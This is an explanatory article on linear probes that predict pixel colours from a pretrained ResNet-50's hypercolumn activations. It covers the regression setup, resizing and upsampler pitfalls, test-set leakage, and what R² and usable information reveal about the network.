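# Predicting pixel colours from a pretrained convolutional network's activations, and what the predictor shows about the network

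## Convolutional networks, their layers, and the stack of activations above a pixel

A pixel-colour readout is a formula that estimates the red, green and blue values of each pixel in an image from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the image. The network has usually been trained for another task, most often naming the main object in a photograph, and the readout leaves it unchanged. The readout is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Comparing the estimates with the original colours gives evidence of how much of the image the activations preserve, even though the network's task never required it to reproduce the image.

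### Filters, channels and receptive fields

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers. A convolutional network turns this grid into a succession of other grids. Its basic component, the convolutional layer, slides a small window, often 3 by 3 positions, across its input and computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the window at each position. Each set of weights is called a filter. Applying one filter at every position produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, and a layer has one channel for each of its many filters. The numbers in these channels are called activations. Training on many labelled images adjusts the weights until the last layer's output tends to match the labels.

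Most layers then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This can remove colour information from a channel. For example, a filter might have a window of one pixel, with weight +1 on red, −1 on green and 0 on blue. A reddish pixel with values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.7. A greenish pixel with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 gives −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Every pixel with more green than red also gives 0, so this channel can't distinguish between them. But a second filter with the signs reversed keeps what the first one drops, and subtracting the second channel from the first gives the exact difference between red and green. This subtraction is a small linear readout that needs both channels to recover the difference.

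A layer can move its window more than one position at a time. If it moves the window two positions, its output grid is half as wide as its input. These steps multiply through the network, so after five halvings, neighbouring positions in the grid are 32 image pixels apart. This distance is called the grid's stride.

A late layer's window covers only a few positions of the grid before it, but each position depends on its own window in the layer before that, and so on back to the image. The region of the image that can affect an activation is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the width of this region as one pixel plus an amount for each layer, which is the window's width minus one, times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A 3 by 3 window therefore adds 2 pixels at the start of a network and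 64 pixels where the earlier strides multiply to 32.

### One photograph through ResNet-50

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed ResNet-50, one of a family of residual networks. Each block of layers computes a correction to its input and adds it to that input. A ReLU follows the addition, so every activation at the end of a block is zero or positive. He, Zhang and colleagues trained the family on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. They also randomly altered the photographs' colours during training, a standard way to make a classifier less sensitive to lighting.

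ResNet-50 takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters, each 7 by 7, and moves them two pixels at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. A pooling layer, which has no weights and keeps the largest number in each 3 by 3 window, halves the grid again. Sixteen blocks follow in four groups, and each block has three convolutions (1 by 1, 3 by 3, 1 by 1). Every group after the first begins by halving the grid.

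| Output of | Grid | Channels | Stride (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels wide) | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 7 | 802,816 |
| First group (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 35 | 802,816 |
| Second group (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 99 | 401,408 |
| Third group (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 291 | 200,704 |
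| Fourth group (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 483 | 100,352 |

After the last grid, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions and computes 1,000 class scores from the averages.

The grid sizes and channel counts come from He and colleagues, and the receptive fields follow from the rule above. The version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is called *resnet50*. It halves the grid in the 3 by 3 convolution of a block, whereas the original does so in the preceding 1 by 1 convolution. By the same rule, the last three receptive fields in *resnet50* are 91, 267 and 427 pixels. Before the first layer, the library also scales each colour to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed spread. A linear readout can undo these steps, so they lose no colour information.

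The totals in the last column suggest where colour might get lost. Each of the first four grids holds more numbers than the image, so their size alone does not force them to lose information. The 7 by 7 grid holds a third fewer numbers than the image. These totals are only a rough guide because a ReLU sets many activations to zero and channels can duplicate one another.

In the original design, the receptive field of any position in the last grid covers the whole photograph, so an activation "above" a blue pixel may depend on something in the opposite corner. Araujo, Norris and Sim note that pixels near the centre of the field have more influence because they reach the activation by more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off in a bell-shaped curve and that the effective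 field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

A backbone is a network trained on one task and reused for another. Freezing it means keeping all its weights fixed. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) follows a typical recipe. It removes the ImageNet output layer, runs each image once through the remaining layers, and trains only a small new component on the result. The aim is to save computation, because refitting a small component takes much less than refitting a whole model. A colour readout needs a frozen backbone for a different reason. If the fit could also change the filters, the network might learn to encode colour during the fit, and a good score would then describe the altered network rather than the one under study.

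### The hypercolumn

Each of the five grids in ResNet-50 has activations that lie over a given pixel of the photograph. The grids differ in size, so which activations lie over the pixel is only loosely defined until interpolation between neighbouring positions resizes all the grids to one resolution. Each pixel then has 64 activations from the first grid, 256 from the second, and so on. Joined end to end, these form a list of 3,904 numbers called the pixel's hypercolumn.

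The word "hypercolumn" comes from neuroscience. Cells in the visual cortex that lie in a line perpendicular to its surface tend to prefer edges of the same orientation, and the preferred orientation turns gradually from one such column to the next. In *Uniformity of monkey striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1974) found that the orientation turns through a full 180 degrees over about half a millimetre to a millimetre along the surface of a macaque's cortex. A set of columns for the left and right eyes took up roughly the same distance. Hubel and Wiesel called a complete set of either kind a "hypercolumn", and concluded that a block of cortex 2 millimetres square holds all the machinery needed to analyse its own small part of the visual field.

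Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues brought the word "hypercolumn" into computer vision in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* (2014). They cite a 1962 paper by Hubel and Wiesel for it, but the term dates from 1974. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose, since their version includes units that respond to whole objects as well as edge detectors.

Hariharan and colleagues wanted to locate objects precisely rather than predict colour. Recognition systems of the time described an image by the output of the network's last layer. That works well for deciding whether a photograph contains a horse but badly for tracing the horse's outline, because the last layer responds in much the same way wherever the horse stands and however it holds its legs. An early-layer filter that responds to bars can locate a bar precisely, but it cannot tell a horse's leg from a tree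 trunk. Hariharan and colleagues therefore combined early and late layers. In one example they joined 256 channels from an early layer, 384 from a middle one and 4,096 from a late one, skipping the layers between because adjacent layers are strongly correlated.

"Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization" tests the stack on three tasks. The first was to find and outline every object of a given category. An earlier system scored 49.7 on a precision measure that accepts an outline if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Replacing that system's last refinement step with hypercolumns, training the network further and correcting the bounding boxes raised the score to 52.8. The paper's headline score of 60.0 also reflects a larger network and a rebuilt pipeline. The second task was to locate keypoints such as wrists and knees, and the score rose from 15.2 to 18.5.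 The third was to label the parts of people and animals, and hypercolumns beat the last layer alone by 6.6 points on average.

A more informative comparison keeps the network and pipeline the same and changes only the features. The last layer alone scored 44.0, and the stack scored 49.1. When the test required 70 per cent overlap, the scores were 16.3 and 29.1. The stack helped more when the outline had to be more exact, as we would expect if the early layers contribute information about position.

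A colour readout uses the same stack of activations but differs in most other ways. Hariharan and colleagues predicted labels instead of colours, and they retrained the network for their best results. They also used different classifiers in different parts of the frame, because something that looks like a nose is probably part of a person if it is near the top of a bounding box and probably background if it is near the bottom. A single classifier for the whole frame scored 2.4 points lower at the stricter threshold but still did better than the earlier system. A shared colour readout likewise uses one set of weights for every pixel.

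*PixelNet* (2017) describes a linear predictor on hypercolumns as the dominant design for pixel-by-pixel tasks by that year. When Bansal, Chen and colleagues replaced the linear predictor with a small nonlinear network on the same layers, their score for labelling each pixel with an object class rose from 62.4 to 67.4. They also trained the backbone in both cases, so the comparison does not isolate the predictor completely, but it suggests that the stack held information a linear map could not extract.

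The technique is still used. *Ensemble Learning with Sparse Hypercolumns* (2026) builds its stacks from all five blocks of VGG16, an older convolutional network, which gives 4,964 numbers for each of the 50,176 pixels in an image. *DINO-MVR* (2026) does something similar for medical images with a frozen transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and has no sliding filters. It joins the outputs of the last three blocks at each patch. These three grids are the same size, so they can be stacked without resizing, but the stack doesn't include an early, fine-grained layer.

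### Linear regression and R²

The weights of a readout come from linear regression. For the red value of a pixel, the readout has the form

estimated red = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₉₀₄h₃₉₀₄

where the h's are the pixel's hypercolumn and b is a constant. Regression chooses b and the w's so that the squared differences between estimated and true red, summed over many example pixels, are as small as possible. Green and blue get weights of their own, which makes 11,715 fitted numbers in all for the ResNet-50 stack.

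R² measures how good the estimates are on images not used in the fit. Suppose the stack had only one channel and the regression had produced the rule "red = 0.1 + 0.2h", where h is the activation. Four new pixels have activations of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, so the rule estimates red values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The true values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared errors add up to 0.02. Guessing the average, 0.5, for every pixel would give a total of 0.20. R² is one minus the ratio of the first total to the second. Here it is 0.9, which means the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in red among these pixels. Perfect estimates score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and estimates worse than the average score below zero. Negative scores can easily happen on new images when the regression has fitted chance patterns in the old ones.

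### From a score to a conclusion about the network

We can now ask how well a linear map can predict a pixel's colour from the stack, and what a high or low score shows about the network. The second question is much harder, because people tend to draw several conclusions at once from a good score. They may conclude that the activations contain colour information, that a linear map can extract it, that training put it there, or that the network uses it to classify.

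A high R² on new images supports fairly directly the claims that colour information is present in the activations and that it can be read out linearly. It does not show that training put the information there, since the toy pair of red-minus-green filters would pass colour on just as well if their weights had been drawn at random. It also does not show that the network uses the information, because later layers might give those two channels a weight of zero.

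Low scores are ambiguous too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method similar to the colour readout, but it reconstructs patches of each layer's input, which is the image itself only at the first layer. The experiment fits a linear map on 40,000 images and then adds a small nonlinear part. At layers that compress their input, wider nonlinear decoders kept recovering more, so the paper treats its scores as lower bounds. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) moves further from the linear case by training convolutional decoders to reconstruct full-colour photographs from ResNet-50's 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 grids. If such a decoder recovers a colour that the linear readout misses, the grid contained that colour in a form that no weighted sum could recover.

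## How the predictor is built, and what resizing does to each layer

Fitting a colour readout takes a trained network, a few thousand photographs and one linear regression. The example is again ResNet-50, with the same five layers.

### From photographs to hypercolumns

Each photograph gets the same preprocessing that the backbone's training used, then passes through the frozen backbone once. The preprocessing is easy to get wrong. Perone's *Convolutional hypercolumns in Python* includes a short program that extracts hypercolumns from VGG16, and Perone acknowledged after a reader's comment that the code left out the subtraction of the mean colour. The regression's target is still the photograph's original colours, on a scale from 0 to 1.

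Bilinear interpolation then enlarges every grid to 224 by 224. It gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid positions, and nearer positions get larger weights. If a pixel lies a quarter of the way from position A to position B, and level with both, its value is three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's. In general, the enlarged activations at pixel p are

f(p) = Σₖ α(p,k) F(k)

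where F(k) is the list of activations at grid position k. The weights α(p,k) are never negative and add up to 1 for each pixel. They depend only on distances, so they are the same for every channel and every photograph.

Joining the five enlarged grids gives 3,904 numbers at each of 50,176 pixels. At four bytes per number, the stack for one photograph takes about 784 MB. The original grids contain the same information in about 9 MB.

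The resizing can also put activations in the wrong place. By default, PyTorch's resizing function places each grid value at the middle of its cell, which for a stride of 32 is 15.5 pixels in from the cell's corner. But the padding in PyTorch's ResNet-50 centres the first receptive field on the photograph's corner pixel, with the rest following at 32-pixel intervals. The default therefore shifts the last grid by 15.5 pixels across and down, and the first convolution's grid by only half a pixel. Placing each value at the centre of its receptive field avoids this shift.

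The next step, standardisation, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the training photographs alone. Layers can differ greatly in scale. Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (*Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization*, 2016) found this in VGG16 and rescaled each layer so that its mean squared activation was about 1. When Bansal and colleagues trained a linear predictor of object classes, it scored 3.6 with unscaled layers and 62.4 with normalised ones.

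That collapse is partly a result of fitting the predictor by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps and works poorly when inputs have very different scales. An exact least-squares solution would make the same predictions at any scale, because a weight can shrink as its channel grows. With ridge regression, the usual method for a colour readout, the predictions do depend on scale.

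### Why a few pixels per photograph are enough

The regression can be trained on a sample of the 50,176 hypercolumns in a photograph. Bansal and colleagues computed hypercolumns only at sampled pixels, interpolating between the four nearest positions in each layer. For a linear predictor on 1,056 channels, using 2,000 pixels instead of every pixel cut memory from 2,267 MB to 322 MB and made training more than six times as fast. Larsson and colleagues used only 128 random pixels per image, which reduced the memory for hypercolumns from 1.7 GB to 13 MB.

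Sampling only some of the pixels in a photograph loses little precision because pixels in the same photograph resemble one another. Suppose some quantity has a correlation of 0.1 between any two pixels of a photograph. The variance of its average over m pixels is then 0.1 + 0.9/m times the variance at a single pixel. This factor is 0.109 with 100 pixels and 0.100 with all 50,176. Adding the other 50,000 pixels therefore barely reduces the variance of the average, whereas adding a second photograph halves it.

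Experiments support this. Bansal and colleagues scored 44.6 for object classes when they trained on 4 per cent of the pixels in each image, and 44.4 when they trained on all of them. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* is a closer parallel, although its linear map reconstructs each layer's own input rather than colours. For a ResNet-18 trained on small images, spreading 50,000 training patches over anywhere from 3,125 to 50,000 images changed R² by at most 0.0034. Taking 64 or 256 patches from each of 2,500 images changed it by no more than that. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the largest change was 0.0104.

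For the ResNet-50 stack, sampling 50 pixels from each of 5,000 photographs would give 250,000 hypercolumns, or 64 per channel. They would take up 3.9 GB, about as much as five dense stacks.

### Ridge regression

Ordinary regression runs into trouble when channels nearly duplicate one another. If two channels are almost identical, weights of +1,000 and −1,000 almost cancel, and the tiny difference between the channels can then be used to fit chance patterns in the training pixels. On new photographs, the same weights magnify noise. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty on large weights. For one colour, it chooses the constant b and the weights w to minimise

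Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the true colour value of sampled pixel i, hᵢ is its standardised hypercolumn, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty leaves b alone. Since every channel has a mean of zero, b is simply the average of the colour over the training pixels, and the weights have an exact formula:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

Here H has one row per sampled pixel and one column per channel, y holds the colour values minus their average, and I is the identity matrix. Adding λI guarantees that the inverse exists, even with fewer pixels than channels. The same inverse works for red, green and blue.

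The formula also makes it practical to fit the predictor to many pixels. HᵀH is a 3,904 by 3,904 matrix however many pixels are used, and each pixel adds its own contribution to it. A program can therefore process the photographs one at a time, updating the matrix and then discarding the hypercolumns.

Scale matters because ridge regression penalises squared weights. If a channel's values are 100 times smaller than another's, it needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, which makes its penalty 10,000 times larger. Without standardisation, ridge regression would tend to ignore colour in a layer just because its activations are small.

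Even after standardisation, the ridge penalty shrinks the weights more along directions in which the activations vary little. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, splits the activations into independent directions, each a fixed mixture of channels. Compared with ordinary regression, ridge multiplies the weight along each direction by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the training activations vary in that direction. If d² is nine times λ, the direction keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and if d² is a ninth of λ, it keeps 10 per cent. A large λ can therefore make the predictor miss colour information that is present in the network as a faint but reliable signal. Whoever fits the predictor should try a range of λ values and keep the one that predicts best on a separate set of photographs.

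### Testing on new photographs

The final score must come from photographs used neither to fit the predictor nor to choose λ. If random pixels were held out instead, a test pixel would usually have a close neighbour of nearly the same colour among the training pixels.

The problem is worse in deep layers. Each cell of the last grid covers 1,024 pixels, so 41 photographs contain only 2,009 cells. The layer has 2,048 channels, so a linear map without a penalty could generally assign any colour to each cell, whether or not the channels encode colour. It would then predict test pixels from the same cells well because it had memorised nearby colours.

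Work on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel, shows how large the effect can be. Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, trained classifiers to name the land cover at each pixel of a single scene from the 9 by 9 patch around it. The best network was right 96.17 per cent of the time when training and test pixels were mixed at random, but only 55.20 per cent when the training pixels came from areas more separate from the test pixels. Some of the drop may be because training pixels from fewer places give a less varied sample of each kind of land.

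Overlapping patches explain only part of such gaps, because the similarity of neighbouring pixels can also inflate the score on its own. In *Adaptive Band Selection for Hyperspectral Classification with Spatially Disjoint Evaluation* (2026), a small network that took one pixel at a time as input lost 36.91 points on the same scene when tested on separate blocks with a buffer between them.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) cites a review by Roberts and colleagues that found the same problem in ecology. Random splits seriously underestimate the error when observations depend on one another, so the review recommends holding out whole blocks of data. For photographs, the obvious block is the whole image. This also rules out a popular shortcut for choosing λ, a formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* that gives the error on each observation when it is left out of the fit, without refitting.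 If the observations are pixels, the left-out pixel's neighbours are still in the fit.

### Projecting first and resizing afterwards

The procedure so far enlarges thousands of channels and then reduces them to three colours. The reverse order gives exactly the same answer. Let Wₗ be the part of the readout that applies to layer l, with three rows for the three colours. Standardisation only rescales each channel and shifts it by a constant, so Wₗ and the constant b can absorb it. The estimated colour at pixel p is

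b + Σₗ Wₗ [Σₖ αₗ(p,k) Fₗ(k)] = b + Σₗ Σₖ αₗ(p,k) [Wₗ Fₗ(k)]

On the left, the inner sum enlarges a layer, and Wₗ then turns the result into colours. On the right, Wₗ first computes a colour, Wₗ Fₗ(k), at each grid position separately, and interpolation then enlarges the resulting small colour image. The two sides are equal because both steps are weighted sums and the same Wₗ applies at every position.

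For example, suppose position A has activations 2 and 1 in its two channels, and the neighbouring position B has 4 and 3. The weights for red are 0.2 and −0.1. A quarter of the way from A to B, the interpolated activations are 2.5 and 1.5, which give a red value of 0.35. Computing red first gives 0.3 at A and 0.5 at B, and interpolating a quarter of the way between these also gives 0.35.

Hariharan and colleagues used this identity to save computation, and credited earlier work by Barron and colleagues with the same insight. In ResNet-50, it cuts the multiplications by the readout's weights from 588 million to 7 million per photograph. The identity doesn't hold for nonlinear readouts. If two positions have values −1 and 1, interpolating to the midpoint and then applying a ReLU gives 0, but applying the ReLU first gives 0.5.

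### Each layer contributes a small colour image

The identity means that each layer contributes only a smoothly enlarged grid of colours to the prediction, with one colour per grid position, however many channels the layer has.

| Layer | Colour image it contributes | Numbers | Share of the photograph's 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 25% |
| First group | 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 6.3% |
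| Second group | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 1.6% |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 588 | 0.4% |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 | 147 | 0.1% |
| All five | | 50,127 | 33% |

The readout turns the last grid's 100,352 activations into 147 numbers. The whole stack has at most 50,127 degrees of freedom, meaning numbers that can vary independently from one photograph to the next. The practical figure is probably closer to 37,632, because the finest grid could closely approximate anything the coarser ones contribute. Deep layers can still correct the colour of a broad area, but nearly all the fine detail has to come from the first convolution. Without that layer, the limit drops to 12,495, about 8 per cent of the number of pixel values.

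Neighbouring positions in the last grid are 32 pixels apart, and the enlarged colours can only change gradually between them. A red stripe 10 pixels wide on a grey wall would therefore appear in this layer's prediction as, at best, a faint reddish band several times wider than the stripe, even if some of the layer's 2,048 channels recorded exactly where in the cell the stripe lay.

If a layer has a stride of 2 and four channels that copy the red values of the four pixels in each cell, it keeps all the information about red. But the shared readout can output only one red value per cell, such as the average of the four. A low score for a deep layer may therefore mean either that its channels lack colour information or that they hold it at a finer resolution than the stride.

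### Readouts with more weights

One remedy is to give the readout separate outputs for each pixel inside a cell. In the four-channel example, the output for the top-left pixel would put a weight of 1 on the first channel, the output for the top-right pixel would put a weight of 1 on the second, and so on, so the readout would recover every red value. The same weights would still apply to every cell. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* uses this kind of readout, with a linear map that reconstructs the whole patch of input the filters covered at a position from the activations there. A high R² in that experiment can therefore partly reflect detail that resizing would remove.

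Hariharan and colleagues let their classifiers use activations from around a grid position as well as those directly above the pixel. Doing this for colour would give the readout more evidence, but it would still produce only one colour per grid position.

The other option is to fit separate weights for each pixel position in the frame. This can also recover detail within a cell, because neighbouring pixels don't share weights. The three designs compare as follows for the last grid alone.

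| Readout from the 7 × 7 grid | Fitted numbers | Most degrees of freedom per photograph | Training examples per photograph for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, then resizing | 6,147 | 147 | 50,176, nearly all redundant |
| Separate outputs for each pixel in a cell | 6,294,528 | 100,352 | 49 |
| Separate weights for each position in the frame | 308,431,872 | 100,352 | 1 |

The final column shows the drawback of giving each position its own weights. Each set gets only one example per photograph, so 5,000 photographs provide 5,000 examples for 2,048 channels. Hariharan and colleagues also had too few examples for their object classifiers, some of which had only a few hundred training objects. They trained a 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 grid of classifiers and interpolated between their outputs, which also made the predictions change gradually across the frame.

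Position-specific weights also make the results harder to interpret. A readout with a separate constant at each position can learn, without using any activations, that blue is common at the top of outdoor photographs because the sky is often there. The right baseline for such a readout is the average colour at each position in the training photographs. A readout that uses the same weights at every position is not given the position directly, although the activations may contain some information about it.

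### Upsamplers that look at the photograph

Bilinear interpolation blurs edges because it ignores the photograph when it enlarges a grid. Many newer methods use the photograph as a guide, which makes sense for labelling objects because an object's outline usually follows a visible edge. In a colour readout, however, the guide already contains the colours being predicted, so they can reach the prediction through the upsampler without passing through the backbone.

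Joint bilateral upsampling (2007) is the simplest example. It multiplies each grid position's distance-based weight by a second factor, which is larger when the pixel's colour is closer to the average colour of that position's cell. Suppose a shared readout estimates red as 0.2 in a dark cell and 0.8 in the bright cell next to it. A bright pixel lies just inside the dark cell, 0.35 of the way from its centre to the bright cell's centre. Bilinear interpolation estimates the pixel's red as 0.41. With the same activations and readout, joint bilateral upsampling can give nearly all the weight to the bright cell, which raises the estimate to almost 0.8.

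Fromme, Markowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Pixels*, measured how much such a guide can help. They used a frozen transformer for hyperspectral images and a classifier that named the patches of a colour chart, a task similar to colour prediction. Their main measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions near the patches' outlines, rose from 13.3 per cent with bilinear interpolation to 67.2 per cent with joint bilateral upsampling. The activations and the classifier stayed fixed, so the whole gain came from the upsampler. Classifying the raw spectra without any network scored 63.2 per cent.

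In methods like this, the guide sets only the weights. Each enlarged activation is still an average of nearby grid values, so projecting the activations before enlarging them still works. The 7 by 7 layer contributes the same 147 numbers, but the photograph now determines where each one appears. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights by matching low-level image features to features from the backbone. *NAF* (2025) derives them from the image alone. *PixelUp* (Singh, Nihal and Hoskere, 2026) adds a second pretrained network to the guide, so a colour score obtained this way would depend on two networks.

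*Upsample Anything* (2025) would be an especially poor choice for a colour readout. For each photograph, it shrinks the image to the size of the feature grid and adjusts the upsampling weights until they reconstruct the full-size colours. It then applies those weights to the backbone's activations. Even if a layer encoded only the average colour of each cell, the readout could produce a detailed colour image, because the method had already fitted the weights to the photograph's colours.

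Other upsamplers put the guide's values into the activations themselves. The guided filter, which Fromme and colleagues also tested, fits each enlarged channel as a linear function of the guide within small windows. Where a channel varies with colour, its new values therefore include a multiple of the pixel's own colour, which a linear readout can use directly. *FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) offers both a trainable form of joint bilateral upsampling and a small network trained separately for each photograph. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and colour and outputs its enlarged activations.

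Fu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a frozen transformer's coarse activations and then applied it unchanged to enlarged ones. Its score for labelling pixels was 42.4 with bilinear interpolation, 43.4 with the bilateral version and 47.4 with the version that takes colour as an input, which is a real improvement in labelling. A colour predictor's score would also rise if the upsampler copied detail from the photograph into the features, which counts as an error in other tasks. Singh and colleagues observed that earlier upsamplers let image texture leak into the features around object boundaries, and Fromme and colleagues saw joint bilateral upsampling copy texture, reflections and noise from images of tissue when they set it to follow the guide closely.

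Anyone using a guided upsampler can measure its contribution without the backbone. They can average the photograph's colours in each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 147 numbers, and then enlarge the grid once with bilinear interpolation and once with the guided method. Any difference between the two scores comes from the guide.

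## What the prediction score measures

The R² of a colour readout extends the earlier single-colour example to all three colours. Write y(i,c) for the true value of colour c at pixel i, ŷ(i,c) for the estimate, and ȳ(c) for the average of that colour over all the test pixels. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (y(i,c) − ŷ(i,c))² / Σ (y(i,c) − ȳ(c))²

Both sums run over every pixel and all three colour channels, so the channel that varies most has the most influence on the score. The denominator includes differences between photographs as well as within them. A readout that predicted only each photograph's average colour would therefore score above zero without recovering any detail.

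Papers on image reconstruction often report PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) instead of R². Both scores depend on the mean squared error, which equals (1 − R²) × V, where V is the variance of the colour values. For colour values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error). If V is 0.05, a typical value lies about 0.22 from the average.

| R² | Mean squared error | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
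| 0 | 0.05 | 13.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 16.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 23.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 33.0 |

The conversion depends on the photographs. On a less varied set with V = 0.02, a PSNR of 23.0 corresponds to an R² of only 0.75. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claiming a network represents something linearly is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A colour score is likewise well defined only when these are stated.

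A few very good reconstructions can raise an average PSNR a lot while hardly changing R². For example, if two photographs have mean squared errors of 0.01 and 0.0001, their PSNRs are 20 and 40 dB, which average 30 dB. Computing PSNR from their average error, 0.00505, gives 23.0 dB.

### Information that is present and information that is usable

Claude Shannon's mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for an observer who can carry out any computation. Processing either quantity can't increase it, a result called the data-processing inequality. ResNet-50 computes the activations of its third group of layers from those of the second, so the third group's activations can't contain more Shannon information about the photograph's colours than the second's do.

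This measure hardly distinguishes one layer from another. An appendix to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* points out that a fixed encoder with real-valued outputs gives different outputs for different digital inputs, so no information about the input is lost. Its experiments had to add noise to the outputs before the information in them distinguished one encoder from another.

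In practice, very different images can have almost the same activations. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at one layer of ResNet-50 approximated those of a photograph of a dalmatian. Matching an early layer reproduced the photograph almost perfectly, but matching either of the last two groups of layers produced a dog with different spots. With an untrained ResNet-50, the spots were lost at the third group, even though that layer had more activations (over 369,000) than the image had values (268,203). At the untrained network's last group, adjusting the image brought its activations closer to the target but moved the image further from the original.

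Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that takes the observer's limits into account. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They fix a class of allowed readouts. Each readout gives a probability to the target's true value, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. The uncertainty about the target is the smallest average penalty that any readout in the class can achieve. Usable information is the uncertainty without the activations minus the uncertainty with them.

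For a linear readout, this reduces to R². Suppose each allowed readout predicts a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a linear function of the activations. With a suitable width, the penalty is the squared error plus a constant. Without the activations, the smallest squared error is the variance of the colours. The activations reduce this to the variance that the best linear map leaves unexplained. The reduction is R² times the total variance, as Xu and colleagues showed.

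Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Decrypting a message increases it, and so does turning pixels into features from which a linear classifier can identify the object. Pixel colours are an unusual target because a linear predictor can recover them exactly from the input, so no layer can exceed the input's R² of 1. A later layer can still score higher than an earlier one if it makes colour easier to extract again. Usable information also has a direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, so how well activations predict colours generally differs from how well colours predict activations.

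### Weak and strong readouts

A linear score is a lower bound on what any wider class of readouts that includes all linear maps could recover. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* tested how closely such scores follow Shannon information, using black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels, where the information can be calculated exactly. The rank correlation between R² and Shannon information was 0.85 for a linear decoder, 0.90 after adding a small nonlinear part, and 0.97 for the best possible decoder.

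Researchers who study language models, where a readout is usually called a probe, have argued for years about whether to use the strongest one available. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a strong probe could learn the task by itself. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also set a control task, which gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that a probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. The neural network's advantage was almost entirely on the control task, so Hewitt and Liang preferred probes with a large gap between the two scores, which they called selectivity.

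Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, and that the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. But they also showed that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. They therefore questioned whether probing for such properties is well founded, and called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

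Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, and concluded that this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes selectivity as a way to tell whether a probe's success reflects the representation.

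The two camps are answering different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a layer still contains a colour in any form should use the strongest decoder they can fit and test. If the question is whether a weighted sum can recover the colour, the decoder should be linear, because a stronger one could succeed where a weighted sum fails. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) adopted usable information for this reason. They treat the class of decoders as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and say that the reasons for choosing that class should come from outside the theory.

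Memorisation is a modest problem for a linear colour readout. If the colours of 250,000 sampled pixels were shuffled at random, a regression on 3,904 channels would still explain about 1.6 per cent of their variance in the training set (the number of channels divided by the number of pixels), but none on new photographs. Nonlinear decoders need more checking. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* fitted its decoders to shuffled targets, and the widest got an average R² of 0.124, which failed the standard set in advance.

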